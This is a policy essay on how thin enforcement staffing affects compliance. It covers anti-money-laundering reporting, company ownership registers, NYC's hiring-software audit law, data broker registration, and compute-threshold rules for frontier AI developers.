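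Now consider one of the clean-looking transfers. The bank will report even this one if

chance of laundering × chance of investigation × fine > cost of reporting

Each of the two chances is about 1.2 per cent. Multiplied together, they make the average cost to the bank of a $100,000 fine about $15, so if a report costs $100, the bank doesn't file one. Once the fine passes about $672,000, reporting is cheaper, and the bank reports all 1,000 transfers. The reports then give investigators no way to tell which transfers are suspicious, so they can do no better than pick 100 at random. They catch 10 launderers instead of 45, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

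The fine can also be too low. If investigating a transfer costs the bank $20, the bank won't do it unless the fine is at least about $35,000. In Becker's model, a government can set the fine as high as it likes because the offender pays it. Here the fine falls on the bank, which supplies information about possible offenders, and a very large fine makes that information less useful.

Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of reporting, and the bank would start reporting everything only when the fine passed about $1.34 million. If software instead cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, a fine of about $67,000 would be enough to make the bank report everything. Banks and FinCEN disagree widely about how long a report takes. FinCEN has estimated 1.98 hours per suspicious activity report, while a Bank Policy Institute survey put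 it at 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*.

In this model, banks flood the government with reports when legislators try to make up for thin staffing with higher fines and set them too high. Understaffing alone doesn't have this effect. If investigators became half as likely to look into an unreported transfer, the bank would run less risk of being fined for not reporting it, so it would take twice the fine to trigger blanket reporting. Excessive fines could also cause a flood of AI incident reports if developers had to judge for themselves what counts as an incident.

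### Do banks cry wolf?

Takáts reports that fines in the United States rose in the decade before 2006, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and that banks filed more reports. But money-laundering prosecutions fell, while estimates of the amount laundered were stable. This fits the model, but prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 2001.

Italian data suggest the opposite. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that had none. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This comparison is better evidence than a national trend, but it tests the effect of inspections rather than very large fines. In Takáts's model, too, moderate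 pressure improves reporting.

American penalties are rare and large, the combination most likely to make banks file reports defensively. FinCEN lists three civil penalties in fiscal 2025, totalling more than $1.3 billion, and about 335,000 businesses file with it. A rule it proposed in April 2026 would relieve some of the pressure to file defensively. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks cannot detect every illicit transaction and that a compliance programme can be effective even if it misses some.

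### The case for a searchable store

Investigators value suspicious activity reports partly because they can look up someone they already suspect, a use the model leaves out. A real report has names, account details and a written explanation, and it stays in the database for years. The number of other people the banks reported hardly matters for this kind of search.

Agencies searched the data 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. The IRS's criminal investigation arm searched it in 94 per cent of its cases. The main subject appeared in at least one filing in 88.6 per cent of the cases the arm opened. At the FBI, 38.8 per cent of active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to suspicious activity or cash reports.

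FinCEN gives these percentages without a comparison group. With more than 20 million cash reports a year, many owners of restaurants or car washes will be in the database whether or not they have done anything wrong. To show that the filings helped, FinCEN would have to compare suspects with similar people who are not under investigation, or compare cases that investigators worked with and without the data.

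The store of filings is also less useful for finding new suspects. Only 11.7 per cent of the investigations that IRS criminal investigators opened that year originated in a filing, and Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian critic of the reporting rules, finds that the share has fallen four years in a row. The IRS quotes its criminal investigation chief, Guy Ficco, as saying that the data is "often the first signal that something isn't right".

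Both sides can be right, because too many reports make it harder to notice new suspicious activity but still leave useful records to search later. Better software might make the reports more useful as warnings, because it could use their written explanations, which the investigators in Takáts's model never see. FinCEN planned to introduce an AI tool by September 2026 that lets outside agencies search those explanations by meaning.

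### 32.6 million companies at once

While receiving these reports, FinCEN also had to build a register of the owners of small US companies. Congress required this in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 because money launderers and tax evaders often hide behind companies whose owners are not disclosed. From 1 January 2024, most small companies had to send FinCEN the name, birth date, address and identity document of each person who controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it. Companies formed before 2024 had a year to do this, and those formed during 2024 had 90 days.

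FinCEN expected 32.6 million companies to file, which comes to about 120,000 for each of its employees.

| Date | Reports filed | Share of expected filers |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2024 | 6.5 million | 20% |
| 1 December 2024 | about 9.5 million | 29% |
| 1 January 2025 (original deadline) | about 13.7 million | 42% |
| 16 January 2025 | 14.5 million | 44% |
| 31 December 2025 | over 16 million | 49% |

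The first figure comes from The Tax Adviser's *BOI update 6.5 million of 32 million reports filed so far* and the second from PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports*. The January figures come from CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025), and subtracting the filings made from 2 January onward gives the total at the deadline. The last figure comes from the Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026). The percentages are rough, since companies also file corrections and the estimate doesn't cover companies formed in 2025.

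A federal court in Texas suspended the reporting duty on 3 December 2024, four weeks before the main deadline, so nobody will know how many companies would have met it. Companies were filing about a million reports a week in early December. At that pace, the total would have reached roughly 14 million by 1 January, and more than half the companies would have been late unless there was a last-minute rush.

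Many firms had probably never heard of the rule. Wolters Kluwer (2024), a company that sells filing services, polled 4,427 businesses at a webinar, and 9 per cent thought the requirement didn't apply to them. The poll can't measure ignorance well, because people who attend a webinar about a rule already know it exists.

Companies filed nearly 4.5 million reports between the court order and 16 January, mostly when none of them had to. Sean Flynn, whose firm SingleFile helps companies with the paperwork, told CFO Brew that clients had already done the work and wanted to be finished with it. This is some evidence that many small firms will file without any threat. But Congress was presumably looking for other firms. Launderers with shell companies had good reason to wait, and a register that is 44 per cent complete could be missing almost all of them.

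Most of FinCEN's visible work was answering questions. Its contact centre had opened more than 355,000 tickets by the end of 2025, and its list of frequently asked questions grew to more than 120. FinCEN would explain the rules but would not tell a company whether it was covered. Fraudsters also exploited the confusion. Of the 94 comments and complaints that Treasury OIG received about the register, 13 described apparent attempts to trick filers out of money or information.

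FinCEN might have reduced this work by using a form that companies already fill in. One person suggested to Treasury OIG that companies report their owners with their annual filings. FinCEN had considered and rejected this because it expected information passed on by state and tribal authorities to be inconsistent and hard to process. That may be so, but state registries already list the companies that exist, and FinCEN would need a list like that to find non-filers.

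### The exemption of American companies

The courts had removed both nationwide injunctions by mid-February 2025. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not penalise American companies or their owners, and on 26 March FinCEN exempted them. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to report. They had filed about 15,000 of the 16 million reports by the end of the year, and FinCEN expected about 12,000 more each year.

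An appeals court upheld the Corporate Transparency Act that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025), but the exemption remained. On 11 August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and said it would delete what Americans had already reported. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) calls the reporting duty burdensome for law-abiding owners. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. FinCEN intends to finish deleting the data by February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). In November the exemption was still in force and it was unclear whether the deletions had begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to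 Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

Investigators had barely started to use the register. In *Illicit Finance* (2026), GAO reports that six agencies joined a pilot in 2024, their searches dropped sharply that October and stayed low, and three of them later left. The 2025 rule exempted about 99 per cent of the companies previously covered.

The register is therefore weak evidence about how compliance responds to thin enforcement, since enforcement never began. It does show that the ratio of covered firms to staff can also fall because a government exempts firms. Extending a duty to tens of millions of small companies gives their owners a reason to oppose it, and exempting them costs much less than hiring people to check them.

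### The UK register before and after checks

Since 2016, British companies have had to name the people who control them in a free public register run by the agency Companies House. For the first eight years, the agency had almost no power to question what companies wrote, so it registered any form that was complete.

Because the register was public, outsiders could test it. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 controlling owners whose listed age was under two, including one who had not yet been born. The same year a court fined Kevin Brewer, a businessman who had registered companies in the names of politicians to show how easy it was. He was the first person successfully prosecuted for filing false company information, and he had told the politicians what he had done. The American register was confidential, so nobody outside government could have tested it this way.

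Since 4 March 2024, Companies House has been able to query, reject and remove suspicious information. In November 2025 it began requiring new directors and controlling owners to verify their identity, phasing in the requirement for existing ones over the following year. It also raised the online fee for forming a company from £12 to £50, so part of its income grows with the number of new companies.

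These powers should eliminate entries that list toddlers or use stolen names. They will do less to stop people who have verified their identity but are fronting for someone else. Counts of rejected filings, like any case counts, cannot show how much the register has improved. To measure that, Companies House would need to check a random sample of registered ownership claims every few years.

### Choosing which advisers to examine

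Registered investment advisers all file regularly with the SEC, which has to choose which ones to examine. The agency examined about 10 per cent of them in fiscal 2014 and about 15 per cent in 2019, when there were roughly 13,500. At the 2019 rate, it would examine the average adviser about once every seven years.

The SEC managed this increase while the number of advisers was growing, and after it had transferred oversight of mid-sized advisers to the states. It did so partly by reassigning about 100 examiners in 2016 from brokerage firms, which an industry-funded body also examines, to advisers. An agency can do this only if another body oversees the firms its examiners stop covering. By 2023 the SEC oversaw more than 15,000 advisers, so holding the rate at 15 per cent would have taken about 2,300 examinations a year, compared with about 2,000 in 2019.

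Examiners choose firms by looking for signs of risk, such as past disciplinary trouble, conflicts of interest, a sudden change in the business, or a complaint from a client. They also consider how long ago a firm was last examined, and in 2014 they began a special effort to reach advisers that had been registered for years but never examined.

A firm that relies on the average rate can therefore misjudge its own chance of being examined. Suppose the SEC oversees 15,000 advisers and examines 2,250 a year, an average of 15 per cent. If it examines the riskiest 1,000 every other year, that takes 500 examinations a year. The remaining 14,000 firms then each have a 12.5 per cent chance a year, or one examination every eight years on average.

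Much of the information used to choose which firms to visit comes from a form that advisers fill in themselves. A firm that conceals a conflict of interest on the form looks safer and therefore less worth visiting. Tips from clients and visits based only on the time since the last one partly offset this, because neither depends on what the firm discloses.

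## Compliance with AI and data rules already in force

Campaigners could test Britain's company register because it was public and every company had to file an entry. Outsiders have much less information about compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates software that screens job applicants. The city keeps no list of employers that use such software, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

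### Bias audits of hiring software

The city passed the law in late 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. Before using an "automated employment decision tool", an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex and race, and repeat the test every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool.

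The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the figure but sets no minimum for it. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers an employer that uses such a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law can therefore cover only one of two employers using identical software. An outsider cannot tell which one, because coverage depends on how each employer's managers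 use the score.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job applicant might. The students checked a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mostly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

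A search soon after the law took effect had a similar result. The trade journalist Fleischer-Black found published audits from five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no document and cannot tell whether the law required one. They reject the conclusion that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and several are lawful. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may use one in a way the law doesn't cover, or may email its notices to applicants. In other cases the employer is in violation, because it has never heard of the law, is using a tool while it looks for an auditor, or has paid for an audit and kept it private. Students may also have missed documents in obscure parts of a website.

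The compliance rate depends on how many employers use a covered tool, which nobody knows. The table shows what the rate would be under different assumptions about that number, if all 14 employers with audits were covered.

| Share of the 267 employers using a covered tool | Covered employers | Covered employers with a posted audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 52% |
| 30% | 80 | 17% |
| 60% | 160 | 9% |
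| 100% | 267 | 5% |

Even the assumption about the 14 is doubtful, because one employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

Wright and colleagues also emailed the employers to ask what they had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two of the others sent an audit, and the third said it used hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. That employer had looked the same to the students as one that was ignoring the law. The 23 may all have been right, but nobody checked their answers, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging them.

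The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students searched only four months after enforcement began, so posting may have been more or less common elsewhere or later. A larger or more recent search would still not show how many of the employers the law covers. To find out, investigators would need the power to ask each employer what software it uses and how much weight it gives the scores.

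### Why an employer might hide its audit

The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. In a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Some of these people had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had published an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories but took it down before the students began their search, possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

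Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting explains why an employer with a poor result would keep it private. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 obeys the city's law but gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. If it stays silent, the largest fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year. At a 1 per cent chance of that fine, the expected cost is $5,475, far less than that of a discrimination lawsuit. The city cannot reward disclosure by reducing the larger penalty, because that penalty comes from federal law and private plaintiffs.

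The published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is. Employers also omitted a fifth of the ratios from the audits, mostly those for indigenous groups, because the city's rules allow them to leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

### The city's review of 32 companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) identifies the review as Audit Report 2024-N-6 and says the Comptroller found no effective system of enforcement.

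The department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. One company could have several potential violations, so the total doesn't mean that more than half of the 32 broke the law.

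The department had taken the 32 names from lists of employers known to have published an audit, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. Its review therefore covered only companies that had met the law's most visible requirement, and could not have found any that hadn't. The 17 problems came from companies that were probably more conscientious than most.

The Comptroller's staff had in effect rechecked the regulator's work. A shortage of inspectors doesn't fully explain the result, since 32 sets of documents is a small workload. DLA Piper reports that the department didn't use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office about possible violations, although that office was available to help. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's then head told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination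 and had received no new resources to fill the gap. Additional staff with the same training might have reviewed more audits but still missed the same faults.

### Two complaints in two years

The department relied mainly on complaints to decide where to look. It received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by making 12 calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline. Operators routed three calls correctly, sent eight to the state Labor Department, and told one caller to complain to the employer.

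Lost calls can explain only a small part of the lack of complaints. If three out of four complaints were lost, the two received would imply about eight attempts. Even if only one in twenty got through, people would have made about 40 attempts in two years, in a city with more than four million workers.

The larger obstacle is that a rejected applicant has almost no way to recognise a violation. To complain, the applicant has to learn that software played a part in the decision, know that the law requires an audit and a notice, suspect that this employer failed to provide them, and decide that complaining is worth the trouble, even though the law gives job seekers no right to sue. Most people drop out at each step. Suppose an employer illegally uses an unaudited tool to reject 10,000 people. If 5 per cent find out about the tool, a tenth of those know the law, and a tenth of those complain,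 there will be five complaints. If the hotline loses three-quarters of them, about one reaches the department. Repairing the hotline would bring the number back to five, while doubling the share of applicants who learn about the tool would double both the complaints made and the complaints that reach the department.

The notice was supposed to tell applicants about the tool, so an employer that illegally omits it also removes the main reason anyone would complain. Employers that send the notice but make a mistake in the audit are easier to catch, so complaints tend to be about firms that tried to comply.

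Bias is even harder for one person to see than a missing notice, because an impact ratio compares groups and an applicant knows only their own result. In *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI*, the department's current head, Sam Levine (2026), describes the same difficulty with prices that companies set separately for each customer. Levine recounts that women on the Lower East Side organised a boycott in 1902 when kosher meat rose from 12 to 18 cents a pound, because they could all see the new price. With personalised prices, "each of us sees only ourselves". Job applicants could in principle compare results, but they don't know who else applied.

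Complaints can work well where the harm is visible. Clients of investment advisers can read their account statements, and their complaints revealed worse conduct after American regulators moved oversight of some advisers to thinly staffed state offices. Workers in New York also know at once when their shifts change without warning. The same city department that received two complaints about hiring tools recovered $38.9 million from Starbucks for breaking the city's scheduling law.

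The department told the Comptroller that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it would have had little evidence either way, because it had looked at only 32 companies and hardly anyone can recognise a violation. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and get help from the technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

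Sources disagree on whether the department could search on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it. The department could read public websites without any special power, as the students did, but compelling an employer to explain how it uses a score would need one. Without that information, the department faces the same null compliance as everyone else.

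### More staff and more rules in 2026

The department has grown since the audit. Its authorised headcount was 484 in March 2026, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026). By May, when Levine testified to the council on the executive budget, it was 561, the highest in the department's history, with 181 new posts due by fiscal 2029. The number of people at work was lower and had fallen slightly, from 425 to 409. Levine said the first new posts would go to major new laws, but did not mention the hiring law in either testimony.

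The department licenses more than 45,000 businesses and made over 52,000 inspections in the year before the March testimony. That work shares staff with the enforcement of laws on pay, sick leave and delivery work, and the number of rules is growing. The council has banned personalised pricing, and the department has proposed rules on hidden fees and AI chatbots. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement from the department's new research and analytics division and advises companies to list their hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in such warnings, but a team that can analyse data is closer to what enforcing this law requires than a better hotline.

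What the public sees changed less. In August 2026 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The page does list the violations people can report and links to an online form. The council's one new measure on these tools, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, requires a study of their effects on city employees and does not change enforcement.

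Other states are adopting rules that also depend on notices. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions. Cunningham and Witt note that the requirement generally covers any employer with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year. In June the state postponed detailed rules on what the notices must contain. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits. A Connecticut notice must include the tool's trade name, so researchers who collect enough notices could see which employers use the same product, though they still won't learn much about employers that send none.

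### Data brokers missing from a register

People are even less likely to complain about a data broker, a company that sells personal information about people it has no direct dealings with. Most of those people have never heard of the broker. But Vermont, California and Texas each require brokers to register, and each state publishes their names, so comparing the lists shows which brokers registered in one state but not in another.

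The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, two American privacy groups, compared these registers and Oregon's in April 2025. They found that 291 companies registered in at least one of the other three states were missing from California's register, 309 from Vermont's and 524 from Texas's. These are only possible violations, because a company may do no business in a state or may fall outside its definition of a data broker. Texas, for example, exempts companies that earn too little from other people's data or handle too few people's records. The gaps are still much stronger evidence of noncompliance than a missing bias audit, since each company has already registered as a data broker in another state.

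Two registers can also give a rough estimate of how many brokers appear on neither. Suppose 500 brokers register in one state and 400 in another, and 250 are on both lists, so the second list contains half of the brokers on the first. If it also contains half of all brokers, there are 800 in total, of which 650 are on at least one list and 150 are on neither. This works only if both laws cover the same companies and if registering in one state makes a company no more likely to register in the other. The second condition almost certainly fails, because companies with careful lawyers will register in both states and companies that want to hide will register in neither. That makes the overlap too large, so 150 would be an underestimate.

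California fines data brokers $200 for each day they are late in registering. In 2025 its privacy agency fined National Public Data $46,000 for being 230 days late. A breach at the company had exposed Social Security numbers the year before. In early 2026 the agency fined S&P Global, a large financial data company, $62,600 for being 313 days late. In 2024 Texas's attorney general wrote to more than 100 companies suspected of not registering, and in January 2025 sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity, partly for failing to register.

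California fines a data broker $73,000 for a full year of not registering, and registration cost $6,600 in 2025. A broker that cares only about these amounts would register if it saw at least a 9 per cent chance of being caught. But registering also brings a broker to the attention of an agency which, since August 2026, has required brokers to collect consumers' deletion requests through a state website and carry them out. A broker that would lose $100,000 a year by deleting those records has good reason not to register, even if it is certain to be fined $73,000.

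## Frontier AI rules: how many developers they will cover and who will check

Data-broker laws apply to hundreds of little-known companies, while laws on the most powerful AI systems, known as frontier models, apply to far fewer firms, many of them famous. These laws usually cover a developer once it crosses a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

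*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* sets out the practical reasons legislators like compute thresholds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, others can verify it afterwards, and the cost of large training runs keeps small companies and universities below the threshold. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the article recommends using the threshold to decide which models need a closer look.

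### The rules in December 2026

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is ten times higher in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In mid-2026, Illinois became the third state to pass such a law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three state laws as nearly identical, but only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor.

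In California, the full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. Every three months they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

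New York requires the same frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state also requires large developers to register with the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a covered company.

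| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| What firms file | Notice of crossing the threshold; serious incidents | Safety framework, model reports, incidents, quarterly risk assessments | The same, plus registration and a disclosure statement every two years |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
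| Enforcing body | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | DIGIT and the attorney general |
| Staff | – | 10 posts proposed for 2026–27 | First full-time hire in September 2026 |
| Budget | – | $2.8 million proposed | Charged to large developers |
| Models above the trigger, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Firms per staff member | – | About 1, if ten firms qualify | – |

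(A dash marks a missing figure, not a zero.)

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. President Biden's 2023 executive order contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, but President Trump revoked the order. In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) said in August that it was unclear whether the state laws would survive. If they don't, the number of firms they cover will drop to zero at once, much as the number covered by FinCEN's register of company owners nearly did.

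### Ten posts and one hire

The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's staffing proposals. The Office of Emergency Services would get two posts and $618,000 to set up channels for incident reports and risk assessments. The Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, would get eight posts and $2.2 million. The fiscal analysis of SB 53 left out the cost to the Office of Emergency Services because the bill was amended late. Legislators therefore voted for the reporting duty without an estimate from that analysis of what receiving the reports would cost, an omission the OECD finds common.

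New York started later. The state announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, less than four months before the law was due to take effect. Gilman was previously head of compliance at an AI security company. The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that large developers share the cost of New York's oversight office, an arrangement California's law lacks.

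If ten developers are above California's threshold, the state would have one post for each, a far lighter load than FinCEN's. But lawsuits could still overwhelm such a small staff. In the same budget, California's Department of Justice asked for three posts to pursue illegal gambling and expected them to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight posts could handle three to five cases at once and finish one or two a year. The comparison is rough, since the AI posts may not all be for litigation. But if all ten developers broke the law in the same month, most would face little risk of a prompt lawsuit. Enforcement swamping can therefore happen with ten firms as well as with 2,500.

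The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year. New York's original bill set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and amendments cut both by 90 per cent. To keep the expected penalty the same, detection would have to become ten times as likely, which is impossible if the chance was already above 10 per cent. Under the AI Act, a developer with €1 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €30 million.

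Smaller developers above the compute threshold face even less risk of penalties. They must also report serious incidents in New York, but the civil actions that EconoTimes describes are only against large developers. As training gets cheaper, most newly covered firms may be ones that must report incidents but are unlikely to be fined if they don't.

### How many models will exceed the thresholds?

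Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start their forecast with the total computing power used for AI. They expect it to grow about 4.1-fold a year, an average of a detailed projection (3.4-fold) and the historical trend in training (6.3-fold) that gives the projection three times as much weight. They assume that training released models will take 40 per cent of this computing power in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training computation among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023.

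In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest run accounted for about 90 per cent of all training computation. Those trained with between a hundredth and a tenth as much accounted for about 9 per cent. The second group used about a tenth as much computation in total as the first, but each model in it also needed about a tenth as much, so the two groups contained roughly equal numbers of models.

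A fixed threshold captures more models every year as the largest training runs grow. If developers release 15 models a year in each tenfold size range, and the largest run is ten times the threshold, 15 new models a year will exceed it. That number will rise to 30 when the largest run is 100 times the threshold, and to 45 when it is 1,000 times. A threshold that stayed at one-tenth of the largest run would capture 15 a year throughout.

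| Kumar and Manning's forecast | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| New models each year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14–16 | 6–35 |

In the last row, the median rises only from 14 to 16 between 2025 and 2028. The wider range of 6 to 35 shows the uncertainty.

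Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts by estimating the size of the largest training run from spending on hardware, the computing power each dollar buys, and the length of training. It then projects how many notable models developers will release and assumes their sizes will be distributed as in past releases. Its median scenario has about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, has about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030, and an aggressive one has about 80 and 528.

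If the count rises smoothly between the two median figures, about 120 models would be above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2028. That is more than Kumar and Manning's median of 81 but well inside their interval. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts. Both also date from spring 2025, when Epoch AI's data showed only two public models above 10²⁶ FLOP. A count at the start of 2027 would be a useful test, since Epoch AI's three scenarios differ widely by then.

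The database also misses many smaller models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them met its notability criteria. Counts above 10²⁵ FLOP will have the same problem once models of that size are far smaller than the largest.

Kumar and Manning caution against reading their totals as counts of models subject to the Act. The totals may include Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe, image generators that may fall outside the Act, and models released before the duties began. They leave out companies that may acquire duties by modifying someone else's model.

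### From models to developers

An agency registers and fines developers, each of which may release many models. The 81 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast would come from about 14 developers if each had six models, or about 40 if each had two.

The forecast only loosely limits how many developers can train at the largest scale. At most two can if the largest run uses half of a year's training computation, and at most 20 can if it uses 5 per cent. Kumar and Manning treat both shares as plausible and expect more companies to compete at that scale in the coming years.

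Some of the agency's work grows with the number of developers and some with the number of models. Fourteen large developers would send California 56 risk assessments a year, however many models they had. But each new model gives the agency another report to read and could cause incidents of its own, so incident reports could multiply even if no new company entered the market.

The count also depends on what the law treats as a model and as training. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, but a regulator might count two. The AI Act counts computation for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data toward its threshold, while most published estimates omit it. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in its main training run and 2 × 10²⁴ on later improvements would be above the European threshold, though an outside estimate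 might put it below.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models steady, but it would exempt older models that are no safer than before. Epoch AI expects the computation used in the largest training run to grow about 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold every 18 months. If the threshold were one-tenth of the largest run, today's largest model would no longer be covered after about 18 months, with its capabilities unchanged. A developer would also need to know the size of its competitors' largest run to tell whether its own model was covered, and companies often keep such figures secret.

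A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research suggesting that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model three years later with a sixteenth of the computation, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the American and European thresholds. The number of covered models could therefore grow quickly while the law missed new ones as capable as those it was written for. The AI Office can raise or lower the European threshold, so any forecast for 2028 also depends on what officials decide.

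### Incidents and reports so far

Outsiders cannot count the incident reports developers have filed in California or check whether they were on time. California's *SB 53* exempts these reports from the state's public-records law, and New York also exempts the reports filed there. The exemptions may have good reasons, such as keeping security flaws from attackers, but they prevent the kind of test that campaigners ran on Britain's company register.

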